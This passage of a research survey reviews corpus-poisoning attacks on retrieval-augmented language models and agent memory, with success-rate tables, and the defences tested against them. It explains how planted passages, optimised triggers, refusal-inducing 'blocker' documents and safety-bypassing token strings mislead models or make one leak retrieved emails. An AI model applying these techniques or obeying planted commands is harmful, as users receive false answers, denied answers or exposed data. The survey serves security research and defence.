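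Even a "black-box" attacker is assumed to know the exact wording of the question. Similarly, an attacker who poisons training data to change the label of one picture may be assumed to know the exact picture in advance.

An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. This measure slightly overstated the attack's success in some cases. The false passages sometimes set their claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 once repeated the claim with that qualification and also gave the true answer. When people judged the replies instead, the attack's success rate on NQ fell from 97 to 92 per cent against GPT-4 and rose from 97 to 98 per cent against PaLM 2.

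Zou and colleagues also adapted several other attacks to the same task. Because the number of planted texts (N) and the number of retrieved texts (k) were both five, the results show directly what share of the retrieved texts were planted.

| Planted texts | NQ: places taken | NQ: success | HotpotQA: places taken | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
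| Zhong and colleagues' method | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| A string optimised to force the answer | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the target answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, white-box | 100% | 97% | 100% | 94% |

On NQ, texts that met only one condition failed or did much worse than the full attack, but on HotpotQA the false passage did just as well without S. HotpotQA's questions describe the people and things they ask about in more detail, so a passage that answers one probably shares enough of the question's content to rank high without S.

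Zou and colleagues attributed the remaining failures to two causes. Sometimes the retriever also fetched a clean text with the right answer. In other cases, the false passage accidentally mentioned the right answer, for example by explaining what people "typically" call something, and the model gave that answer.

The attack had little effect on other questions. The black-box texts appeared in the retrieval results for 0.3 per cent of 1,000 non-target questions and changed none of the answers. A routine accuracy test would not detect the attack, just as it would not detect targeted poisoning of training data.

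The attack also worked on more elaborate systems, though less reliably. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the fetched texts before using them, gave the target answer to 77 and 78 per cent of NQ questions respectively. An agent that chose its own searches gave the target answer to 72 per cent of NQ questions and 52 per cent of MS-MARCO questions.

### Why five texts matter when k is five

When the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five (k = 5), planted texts took 96 per cent of the places on NQ, an average of 4.8 out of five, so the model saw almost nothing else. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test measures whether a model follows the attacker's texts and leaves out the harder question of whether it can reason about conflicting evidence.

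Zou and colleagues varied both the number of planted texts and k, the number of texts fetched. With k fixed at five, the success rate rose as they planted up to five texts, then levelled off because there were only five places to fill. With five planted texts, the rate stayed high until k passed five, then fell as clean texts filled the extra places. Even at k = 50, when only about a tenth of the fetched texts were malicious, the black-box attack succeeded for 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions.

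Zou and colleagues also controlled directly how many of the five fetched texts were malicious. These are the black-box success rates on NQ.

| Malicious texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

A single planted text among four clean ones misled the model 48 per cent of the time. For most NQ questions, only one of the top five clean texts contains the correct answer, according to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). One planted text therefore usually competes with one correct text, and the success rate is about what choosing between them at random would give. The result need not conflict with *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which describes *PoisonedRAG* as effective only when planted texts outnumber those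 with the correct answer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini because PaLM 2 was no longer available. They used the model both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. The black-box attack succeeded for 62 per cent of NQ questions, a result they attribute mainly to the change of model. Planted instructions, which had done worse than *PoisonedRAG* in the original comparison, now did better, at 94 per cent.

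They then added more texts with correct answers to the corpus. *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate fell to 11 per cent with a medium number of extra texts and to 3 per cent with a large number. In the medium case, planted texts still filled about 2.4 of the five places on average. In Zou and colleagues' test, two or three malicious texts had been enough for success rates of 76 to 84 per cent. The attack probably did worse this time because most of the other places held the correct answer, although the newer model may also have been harder to mislead.

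Qian (2026, *SilentRetrieval*) re-ran *PoisonedRAG* with one planted text per question and a language model as judge, and measured a success rate of 48.2 per cent. The corpus and model also differed from those behind the 48 per cent above, so the close match is partly luck. Later attacks that plant a single text try to get the model to give the planted answer without outnumbering the correct answers.

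The number of poisoned texts a retrieval attack needs thus depends on how many good answers the corpus contains, and hardly at all on its total size. Zou and colleagues' largest test supports this. When they moved the NQ questions to a corpus of 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts, eight times the size of the original, the black-box attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

### Defences in the original study

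Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences.

- **Paraphrasing.** The system rewords the user's question before searching, so that it no longer matches the copy in the planted text. The success rate on NQ fell from 97 to 87 per cent, and on MS-MARCO from 91 to 79.
- **Perplexity.** The system rejects texts with improbable wording. This had worked against gibberish, but GPT-4 writes fluently, and a filter strict enough to catch the planted texts also rejected a large share of clean ones.
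- **Removing duplicates.** This had no effect, because the false passage in each text was different.
- **Fetching more texts.** Raising k to 50 reduced the success rate but did not stop the attack, and the longer prompts made every answer more expensive.

All four change only how the system searches or filters, and none checks who added a text or when. Zou and colleagues also considered defences developed for training data, such as the certified defences of Steinhardt and colleagues, but concluded that most do not apply because the attack does not change the training data.

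### What came from research on training data

*PoisonedRAG* describes its attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, a framework that earlier researchers had developed for attacks on classifiers. The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses particular questions and the wrong answer the system should give to each. Zou and colleagues picked their questions at random and repeated the experiment with new ones. They cite Shafahi and colleagues, Carlini and Terzis, and Carlini, who had done the same with images. They justify the white-box version of the attack by the principle that security should not depend on keeping a system's design secret. Koh and colleagues had justified their attacks on data filters in the same way.

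Attacks on retrieval corpora bypass training. When an attacker poisons training data, the order of the data or later fine-tuning, among other things, can weaken the poison before the model reaches its users. A text planted in a retrieval corpus needs no lasting effect on the model, because the model reads it each time someone asks the targeted question. This probably explains much of the gap between the 97 per cent success rate with five planted texts and the far lower rates of clean-label attacks under realistic conditions.

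But Zou and colleagues assumed, as was long common in work on training data, that the attacker can insert the poison. They added the texts to their own copies of each corpus. As evidence that a real attacker could do the same, they cited an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents could be maliciously edited, and concluded that editing a few pages "would be sufficient".

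Later papers repeated the argument. *TrustRAG* (2025) calls the assumption "sufficiently valid" and cites Zou and colleagues on Wikipedia edits. Zhang, Xin and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues directly. Neither paper adds new evidence about access, so both, like Zou and colleagues' paper, depend on one estimate, made from Wikipedia's edit history in 2021 and 2022.

### How well the 6.5 per cent figure fits retrieval: the author's analysis

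Carlini and colleagues estimated the chance that a single edit, timed just before a Wikipedia dump, ends up in it. They did not study retrieval, and Zou and colleagues did not test the estimate, so how well it applies to a given retrieval corpus has to be inferred from how that corpus gets its text.

The 6.5 per cent figure fits best when a corpus is built from a dump, as the 21-million-text corpus was from a 2018 dump. But the figure is the chance of success for each edit, and the attack in *PoisonedRAG* needs several texts to reach its highest success rates.

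Suppose an attacker edits five articles once each, and each edit has an independent 6.5 per cent chance of reaching the dump. Suppose also that the retriever fetches every text that gets in. The chance that all five get in is about one in 860,000, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.935⁵, or 29 per cent. Weighting the success rates for one to five malicious texts by the chance of each number getting in gives an overall success rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when the researchers insert the texts themselves. If all five texts were in one article, the overall rate would be about 6 per cent, because a single reversion would remove them all.

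These rough numbers are uncertain for the same reasons as the 6.5 per cent estimate, including repeated edits, blocked accounts and Wikimedia's new exports.

The experiments also added each planted text as a separate entry, whereas a real edit would be part of an article that the operator then cuts into 100-word pieces. The planted text, at perhaps 40 words, would share a piece with genuine sentences or be split between two, and either could lower its rank or weaken its claim.

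Editors would also notice a question and its answer appearing suddenly in an encyclopedia article, but they might miss more natural wording. In a small study by Qian, reviewers rated 78 per cent of the fluent passages from Qian's own attack as likely to survive review, compared with 12 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' passages. Qian treats this as preliminary evidence of how plausible the passages look, not of whether an attacker could get them in.

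If a corpus follows live pages, the 6.5 per cent figure does not apply, because the attacker has no snapshot to anticipate. The false answer reaches people who ask the question before the system picks up an editor's correction. If ten people a day ask it and the edit lasts 2.5 hours, the average time that Carlini and colleagues give for detecting vandalism, about one person would get the false answer. The attacker has a much better chance of getting the text in than with a dump, but the effect usually doesn't last long.

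**A corpus of other web pages.** Zou and colleagues also mention fake news and malicious websites. An attacker who owns a site can keep a page online as long as they like, so reversion times are irrelevant. The operator's crawler must still visit the site and its filters must accept the page, and the Wikipedia estimate covers neither step.

The figure does not cover a company's internal documents, where access depends on who may upload or edit files and whether anyone reviews them. Zou and colleagues name an insider as the possible attacker, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how often an insider could add a text unnoticed. Depending on the company, the people able to edit the wiki that feeds the chatbot might range from a few employees to all of them.

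*ToxicRAG* (2026), a later attack that plants one document per question, makes no such claim about access. It assumes the attacker can add documents, and states that whether a particular deployment allows this is outside the scope of the evaluation. The 97 per cent in *PoisonedRAG* is likewise best read as the success rate once all five texts are in the corpus.

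## 2024 to 2026: how later retrieval attacks changed the assumptions

*PoisonedRAG* reached its high success rates under conditions that favored the attacker. The attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved, and users asked exactly the expected question. Later researchers changed these conditions and also tested attacks with goals other than producing a single false answer.

### One text per question

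*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. Because the retriever also fetches genuine passages, the planted text is written to discredit them. It begins with a copy of the question, then says that the correct answer is outdated and that the false answer is the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In another, a language model rewrites the template as fluent prose, which is meant to affect related questions too.

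The table shows success rates in per cent when each attack could plant only one text per question. The system fetched five texts and used GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 69 | 83 | 69 |
| An instruction to give the target answer | 85 | 95 | 87 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 97 | 98 | 92 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95 | 97 | 96 |

The *PoisonedRAG* texts reached the top five results on NQ slightly more often than the CorruptRAG texts, so CorruptRAG's advantage comes from its wording. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG. When the researchers supplied more correct evidence, *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate fell from 69 to 14 per cent, while the CorruptRAG template's fell only from 97 to 80 per cent. The number of correct passages therefore matters much less once an attack gives a reason to discount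 them.

*ToxicRAG* turns the same idea into a story. Its text, which runs to about 220 words at most, states the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. Against four small language models, it succeeded on 86 to 91 per cent of NQ questions, compared with 73 to 77 per cent for the rewritten CorruptRAG. On MS-MARCO the results were close, at 61 to 63 per cent for ToxicRAG and 58 to 62 per cent for the rewritten CorruptRAG.

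These tests used unusually small corpora. The full NQ corpus has about 2.7 million passages, but the index in these tests held only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so the planted texts had few competitors. The MS-MARCO index held 9,139 clean passages, and for a third of its questions no planted text reached the top five, which probably explains most of the attack's failures there. Each result also comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different questions.

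*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two passages per question to make the attack harder to detect. Suppose the attacker wants a system to date the Arden Mills bridge to 1931. One passage could say that the town's mill closed in 1931, and another that the bridge opened in the year the mill closed. Neither passage states the false answer, but a model that reads both can deduce it. On NQ, this attack succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time against a filter that looks for passages with abnormal attention patterns inside the model, compared with at most 16.7 per cent for earlier attacks. Larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at deducing the answer.

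### Refusals in place of false answers

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack called jamming, in which the attacker adds one "blocker" document to the corpus so that the system stops answering a particular question. The attack exploits the fact that language models often refuse questions anyway, and that a refusal, unlike a false answer, gives users nothing to check against other sources. A business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. The attack resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocked one chosen email.

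The attacker knows the wording of the question but not the retriever, the language model or the number of passages fetched. They can, however, query the system and edit their own document as often as they like. The document starts with a copy of the question, followed by 50 meaningless tokens, which the attacker improves by trial and error:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random and choose 32 possible replacements for the token there.
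2. Put each version of the document in the corpus and ask the system the question.
3. Keep the version that produces the answer closest to a refusal, according to a separate embedding model.

The search took 160 rounds on average, so a single blocker needed about 5,000 edits and queries. On a live system, the operator would have to index each version before the attacker could test it. If the attacker tested one version at a time and the operator updated the index every hour, the search would take about seven months.

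Shafran and colleagues tested jamming on 100 questions each from NQ and MS-MARCO, with six open models. Blocker documents stopped the system from answering 28 to 73 per cent of the questions it had answered before, depending on the model and the type of refusal. They were among the top five documents retrieved for over 97 per cent of their target questions, and never for any other question. A plain instruction to refuse often worked better on NQ, where it blocked up to 90 per cent of answers, but it only works on models that obey instructions in retrieved text.

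A blocker made for one model rarely worked on another, with success rates of at most 19 per cent among the six open models. Blockers that Shafran and colleagues made directly against larger commercial models prevented answers to three of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini, one for GPT-4o and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Models with better safety scores tended to be easier to jam. Those scores partly reward a reluctance to give unsafe answers, which the attack exploits to deny the user an answer.

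### Triggers in place of exact questions

The attacks described so far target one question at a time. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) instead targets every question that contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. The idea comes from backdoor attacks on training data, but Phantom needs no training. Users type the trigger themselves, as with the film titles that Wallace and colleagues used against text classifiers.

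The planted text must rank high when a question contains the trigger and low when it doesn't. The attack takes n ordinary questions qⱼ, adds the trigger t to each, and searches for the text p that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ [ Sim(p, qⱼ) − Sim(p, qⱼ ⊕ t) ],

where Sim compares the embeddings and ⊕ joins two texts. Suppose a question's embedding is (1, 0) without the trigger and (0.6, 0.8) with it. A text at (0, 1) scores 0 for the first version and 0.8 for the second. Simply repeating the trigger word did not work, because the resulting text never reached the top results.

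The rest of the text contains a command to the language model. Some models followed the command with nothing added. For others, Chaudhari and colleagues added a string of tokens optimised to overcome the model's safety training. Optimising the string requires access to the model's parameters. Phantom is therefore also a prompt injection attack, and its strongest form is a white-box attack.

The main experiments used a corpus of over 8 million passages, 25 questions per trigger and four open models. With one planted text, the models gave the negative opinion the attacker wanted for 80 to 96 per cent of questions, and never did so without the attack. Refusal rates were 67 to 100 per cent with the attack, but some models often refused without it. Gemma-7B, for instance, refused 57 per cent of questions about Spotify before the attack and 67 per cent after it. Harmful behaviour was harder to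 produce. One model insulted the user in 52 per cent of cases, and another made threats in 28 per cent.

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from the files on a user's computer. They did not know which retriever the program used. One planted document made the program give a hostile answer to a question about the Xbox, and another made it print the emails it had retrieved. The researchers reported the attack to Nvidia.

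Another 2024 attack, BadRAG by Xue and colleagues, also uses triggers but needs several planted documents to dominate the search results. Its texts are written by hand, including one that claims all the retrieved material is private, which is meant to make the model refuse to answer. Shafran and colleagues found this approach completely ineffective with only one planted document.

### Agents' memory and altered questions

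Some AI agents store records of past tasks and search them when a new task begins. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacks this memory, or an agent's knowledge base, by planting poisoned records and optimising the trigger that retrieves them. The trigger moves the embedding of any request that contains it into a small, separate region, where the retriever finds the poisoned records. The researchers tested the attack on three agents. Users are unlikely to type an optimised trigger by chance, so the attacker also needs a way to get it into the request.

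In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker has no direct access to the memory. An agent updates its memory at the end of each session and searches it before the next:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t).

Here M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session. U updates the memory, and ρ fetches the context c_t for a new request x_t. The attacker alters what a tool returns to the agent in one session, such as the text of a web page. That text becomes part of τ_t, so the agent may save it to memory and retrieve it in later sessions. The attacker no longer needs write access to the memory store, because it is enough to alter something the agent reads.

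*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to predict what users will ask, but it makes a new assumption that the attacker can add text to every question on its way to the system, for example through a compromised plugin. The added text contains the attacker's own question, which the planted passages match, and the system then answers that question instead of the user's. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent when the text was added without planted passages.

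An attack counts as a success if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and gets the name of a film director will notice. An attacker who can rewrite every question could probably also rewrite the replies, and so would not need to poison anything.

### Cutting, rewording and reranking

Earlier studies mostly used texts too short for an operator to split into chunks before indexing. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting a longer document may separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the false claim.

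The tests used one planted text per question, on a system that retrieved three 128-token chunks. For questions about Harry Potter, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time with Llama3-8B, an open model. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 per cent.

Other studies found that rewording weakened attacks much less. On NQ, it lowered the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* by ten percentage points when five texts were planted, and that of the CorruptRAG template by six points when one was planted. Each planted text in those tests was a whole entry, which may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues did not include CorruptRAG among the four attacks in this comparison.

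Their own attack, Confundo, trains a small language model to write planted texts. The training rewards texts that rank high, produce the false answer, work for several wordings of the question and read fluently. It also splits each text at a random point and scores both parts, keeping the higher reward:

max( R(first part), R(second part) ).

The model can therefore earn a high reward by writing texts in which either half works alone, for example by stating the false answer more than once. Confundo succeeded for 88 per cent of the Harry Potter questions, and its success rate fell by only 7 per cent when the questions were reworded. With other rewards, it could also influence opinions. With one model, it raised the share of negative answers to controversial questions from 6 to 60 per cent.

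Many systems also have a reranker, a second model that processes the question and a passage together. This takes longer than comparing two embeddings but measures relevance more accurately. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, had the retriever select 100 candidates and a reranker choose the best five. They trained the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so containing a copy of it gave planted texts no advantage.

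The table shows success rates on 500 NQ questions, with five planted texts per question and Llama3-8B as the language model.

| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give the target answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, reranker unknown | 91.8% | 63.0% |
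| Yang and colleagues, reranker known | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The last two rows show new attacks designed for systems with a reranker. A language model writes a passage that opens with the false answer, sounds like an encyclopedia and stays on the subject. An attacker who knows the reranker's parameters then changes about 1 per cent of the characters to raise the passage's score. With a single planted text, this attack still succeeded for 58.6 per cent of questions on NQ and 31.6 per cent on MS-MARCO.

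Hu and colleagues found that a reranker did little to stop attacks. Confundo still succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the reranker did not lower the success rate of the best earlier attack. But they used a ready-made reranker without further training, and apparently only to reorder passages that the retriever had already chosen. If so, the planted text stayed in the prompt, whereas a reranker that picks five passages out of 100 can leave it out. Yang and colleagues tested a weak system, which answered only 33 per cent of NQ questions correctly without an attack or a reranker.

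### Different system designs

Korn compared four methods of using retrieved text, all with GPT-5-mini, on 921 NQ questions for which a correct passage ranked in the top ten. The attacker planted one text per question, either a plain false passage or the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. The success rates below for each method count only questions that method answered correctly without an attack.

| Design | Correct without attack | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
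|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model reads the top ten passages at once | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent: the model chooses its own searches | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate: ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive: the model writes code to search about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain passage contained no copy of the question, and in the first three designs the retriever fetched it only about 61.5 per cent of the time. It fetched the CorruptRAG text almost every time. When the retriever did fetch the plain passage in the standard design, the attack succeeded for 49.3 per cent of questions. Better retrieval therefore explains roughly the increase from 31 to 49 per cent, and more persuasive wording explains the larger increase from 49 to 82 per cent. Wording also accounted for most of CorruptRAG's advantage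 in two of the other three designs.

The recursive design resisted the attack best, but it read far more genuine passages than the others. Korn could not tell whether it did better because it reasoned better about contradictions or because it had more evidence against the false claim. The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41 per cent of questions even without an attack, and differences from the original version may have hurt its performance. The attacker did not adapt the text to any of these designs, so an attack tailored to one of them might do better.

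### Access to the corpus

Most of these papers still assume that the attacker has access to the corpus. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* justifies this assumption by citing Carlini and colleagues' study of Wikipedia, as Zou and colleagues had done. Zhang and colleagues point to Wikipedia and public forums. Hu and colleagues assume that the operator collects a document and examine what the operator does with it afterward. *ToxicRAG* states explicitly that it does not address the question of access.

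In 2023, Carlini and colleagues complained that research on training-data poisoning presumed the attacker had access to the data. The same complaint now applies to much of the research on retrieval. Researchers have now estimated an outsider's chances of getting text into training data, but the work on the retrieval attacks described here includes no comparable estimate for a real system's index.

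This matters less for systems that collect text from strangers, as SpamBayes did. Shafran and colleagues consider reviews and customer feedback, which outsiders are supposed to write. Chaudhari and colleagues consider a personal computer, where an attacker can deliver a document by email. Spam filters and moderators may still stop the text, but the attacker clearly has a way to submit it. Access to an encyclopedia or a company's internal documents is much harder to assume.

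The table compares attacks on training data and on retrieval. "Measured" includes simulations on researchers' own copies of the data. "Assumed" covers conditions that researchers granted the attacker and consequences of a system's design that these studies did not test.

| | Training data | Retrieval corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Measured in part: estimates for Wikipedia edits, expired domains and web comments | Assumed: the text gets into the corpus |
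| Knowledge | Assumed: anything from the whole system to almost nothing. Measured: many image attacks work poorly on unknown networks | Assumed: usually the exact question. Measured: rewording cut some attacks by about half |
| Budget | Measured: 250 documents for one backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters | Measured: one text per question or trigger |
| Goal | Measured: lower accuracy, chosen errors, backdoors, biased opinions | Measured: false answers, biased opinions, refusals, leaked passages |
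| Delay before effect | Assumed: until a developer trains and releases a model, often many months | Assumed: until the operator next updates the index |
| Persistence | Measured: some backdoors survive further training and others fade | Assumed: as long as the text stays in the corpus and ranks high enough |
| Removal | Assumed: retraining or unlearning | Assumed: deletion, once the operator finds the text |

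### Official classifications

Official taxonomies classify corpus poisoning differently. NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats it as indirect prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists RAG poisoning as a separate technique. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has separate entries for data and model poisoning, weaknesses in embeddings and retrieval, and prompt injection in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. A planted text containing a command could fall under any of these three entries, which makes it hard to compare incident counts from organisations that use different schemes.

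In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published advice on securing the data that AI systems use. The advice describes two training-data attacks, split-view and frontrunning poisoning, as risks of web-scale datasets, and recommends cryptographic hashes to verify that data has not changed. Hashes can protect a retrieval corpus built from a fixed collection if the collection was clean to begin with, but they offer little protection to a corpus that follows live web pages, because those pages are supposed to change.

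## 2024 to 2026: defences for retrieval and how they are tested

Most defences for retrieval assume that malicious passages are already in the corpus and try to stop them from changing the answer, whereas hashes and better-timed snapshots protect a dataset while people copy it. Many retrieval defences borrow from research on training data. Cinà and colleagues sorted the defences for training data into six families, two of which have a clear counterpart in retrieval.

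| Family | What the defender does | Counterpart in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitisation | Removes suspicious examples before training, as TRIM does | Filtering passages |
| Robust training | Trains in a way that limits the influence of any one example | Combining answers from separate passages |
| Model inspection | Checks a finished model for a backdoor | None, because the model is clean |
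| Model sanitisation | Repairs a backdoored model, for example by fine-tuning | None; the operator deletes the passage instead |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works out what the trigger is | None for most attacks, which have no trigger |
| Test data sanitisation | Detects or cleans inputs that contain a trigger | Partial: rewording the question before the search |

### Voting among models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part by computing a number from it. For images, they added up the pixel values. Because the number depends only on the example, adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

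If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

examples, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. The division by two is there because one poisoned example can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 70 vote for "dog", 25 for "fish" and 5 for "bird". With 22 poisoned examples, the attacker can at best reduce the lead to 48 against 47. It takes 23 to make "fish" win.

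This guarantee holds for each picture individually, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate limited the average loss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

On the MNIST digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images, about 0.8 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, the guarantee held against only nine such changes. The attacks on CIFAR-10 by Shafahi and Geiping used between 50 and 500 poisoned images. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks of that size, though the vote might still withstand them.

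Small parts make poor training sets, which limits the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) nevertheless argues that no defence can outperform it by more than a constant factor, if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

### Voting among passages

A RAG system can hold a vote with a single model by having it answer the question several times from different passages. This avoids training hundreds of language models, which would be far too expensive. Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced this method, called RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, which may contain just one passage each, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers.

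Suppose the system fetches ten passages about the Arden Mills bridge and at most three are poisoned. If the model answers from each passage separately, and the clean passages all lead to "1913", that answer wins by at least seven votes to three, whatever the poisoned passages contain. Without the attack, the vote would have been ten to nil. Each planted passage adds a false vote and pushes a clean passage out of the results, so it reduces the lead by two, as a poisoned example can in Levine and Feizi's method.

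The vote fails if too few clean passages contain the answer. If only two of the seven give the date, the three poisoned passages outvote them. The vote also fails if all ten passages are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee when malicious passages equal or outnumber useful ones. They mostly tested one malicious passage among ten, because they thought an attacker was unlikely to take over most of the top results of a trusted search engine.

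Counting votes is harder with free text than with class labels, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways round this:

- **Keywords.** The system extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages.
- **Decoding.** The model predicts the next token separately for each group of passages, and the system combines the probabilities before choosing a token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one group has only limited influence.

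On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could prove that its answers to 38 per cent of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, provided there were no more malicious passages than assumed. The defence cut the success rates of *PoisonedRAG* and planted instructions from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

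### Clustering and the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by embedding and discards tight clusters. This targets attacks such as PoisonedRAG, whose five texts for a question all contain that question and support the same false answer, so their embeddings lie close together. To avoid discarding clean passages too, TrustRAG checks how much wording the passages share before it removes them. The model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and assesses which information is reliable.

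*TrustRAG* reports tests that removed one component of the defence at a time. Resolving conflicts between the retrieved passages and the model's own knowledge mattered most. Self-assessment helped most at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, perhaps because a few planted texts don't form a recognisable cluster.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (*ShieldRAG*, 2026) compared several defences on 100 NQ questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, five retrieved passages and a mix of poisoned documents from three attacks. Their defence, ShieldRAG, gets a candidate answer from each passage, searches again with a question built around each candidate, and answers from the new passages and the model's own knowledge. All figures are percentages.

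| Defence | Correct without attack | Attack success, 1 poisoned document | 3 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 22 | 41 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 56 | 15 | 40 | 58 |
| TrustRAG | 76 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| ShieldRAG | 87 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

RobustRAG gave little protection here, even against one poisoned document, possibly because there were too few correct votes. Zhang, Xin and colleagues reported that for most NQ questions, only one of the top five clean passages contains the answer. In that case, a single planted passage can tie the vote.

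The other two defences draw on the model's memory, and the model answered 81 per cent of these questions correctly without retrieval. A defence that discarded every passage would therefore have looked excellent in this test, but it would be useless for questions about things the model doesn't know, which are what people mainly use retrieval for.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events. Without an attack, TrustRAG discarded 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent, hardly better than the 3.3 per cent the model achieved with no documents. Changing the threshold for a tight cluster never brought accuracy above 12.6 per cent. On HotpotQA, an older dataset whose questions the model could often answer without documents, TrustRAG discarded only 13 per cent of the documents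 and accuracy fell from 49.1 to 43.7 per cent. Clean passages about the same invented event may resemble one another as closely as planted ones do.

### The copied question

*PoisonedRAG* and several other attacks copy the user's question into their texts, so Jung and colleagues built a simple filter that rejects any passage containing a close match to the question. The filter kept the success rates of *PoisonedRAG*, CorruptRAG and planted instructions below 12 per cent on all three datasets and three open models they tried. Genuine passages rarely repeat a whole question, so the filter had little effect on accuracy.

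They then designed an attack, CamoDocs, that leaves the question out of the planted documents. It combines pieces of a false document with pieces of a harmless one on the same subject, and changes words in the harmless part to spread the documents' embeddings apart. These changes defeat the question filter and weaken clustering. The table shows success rates in per cent on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. *PoisonedRAG* and CamoDocs planted ten documents per question, and CorruptRAG planted one.

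| Defence | *PoisonedRAG* | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the copied question | 7.6 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| Divide-and-Vote | 55.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 |
| RobustRAG | 52.9 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| Isolation Forest (removes outliers) | 61.6 | 53.2 | 76.1 |
| Language model as filter | 60.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Reranker | 61.7 | 80.5 | 61.8 |
| TrustRAG | 8.2 | 30.0 | 29.1 |

CamoDocs was much weaker on the other datasets. Its average success rate across the seven defences was 32 per cent on NQ and 25 per cent on MS-MARCO, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for *PoisonedRAG*. A poisoned text that leaves out the question is harder to filter, but it is also harder to retrieve.

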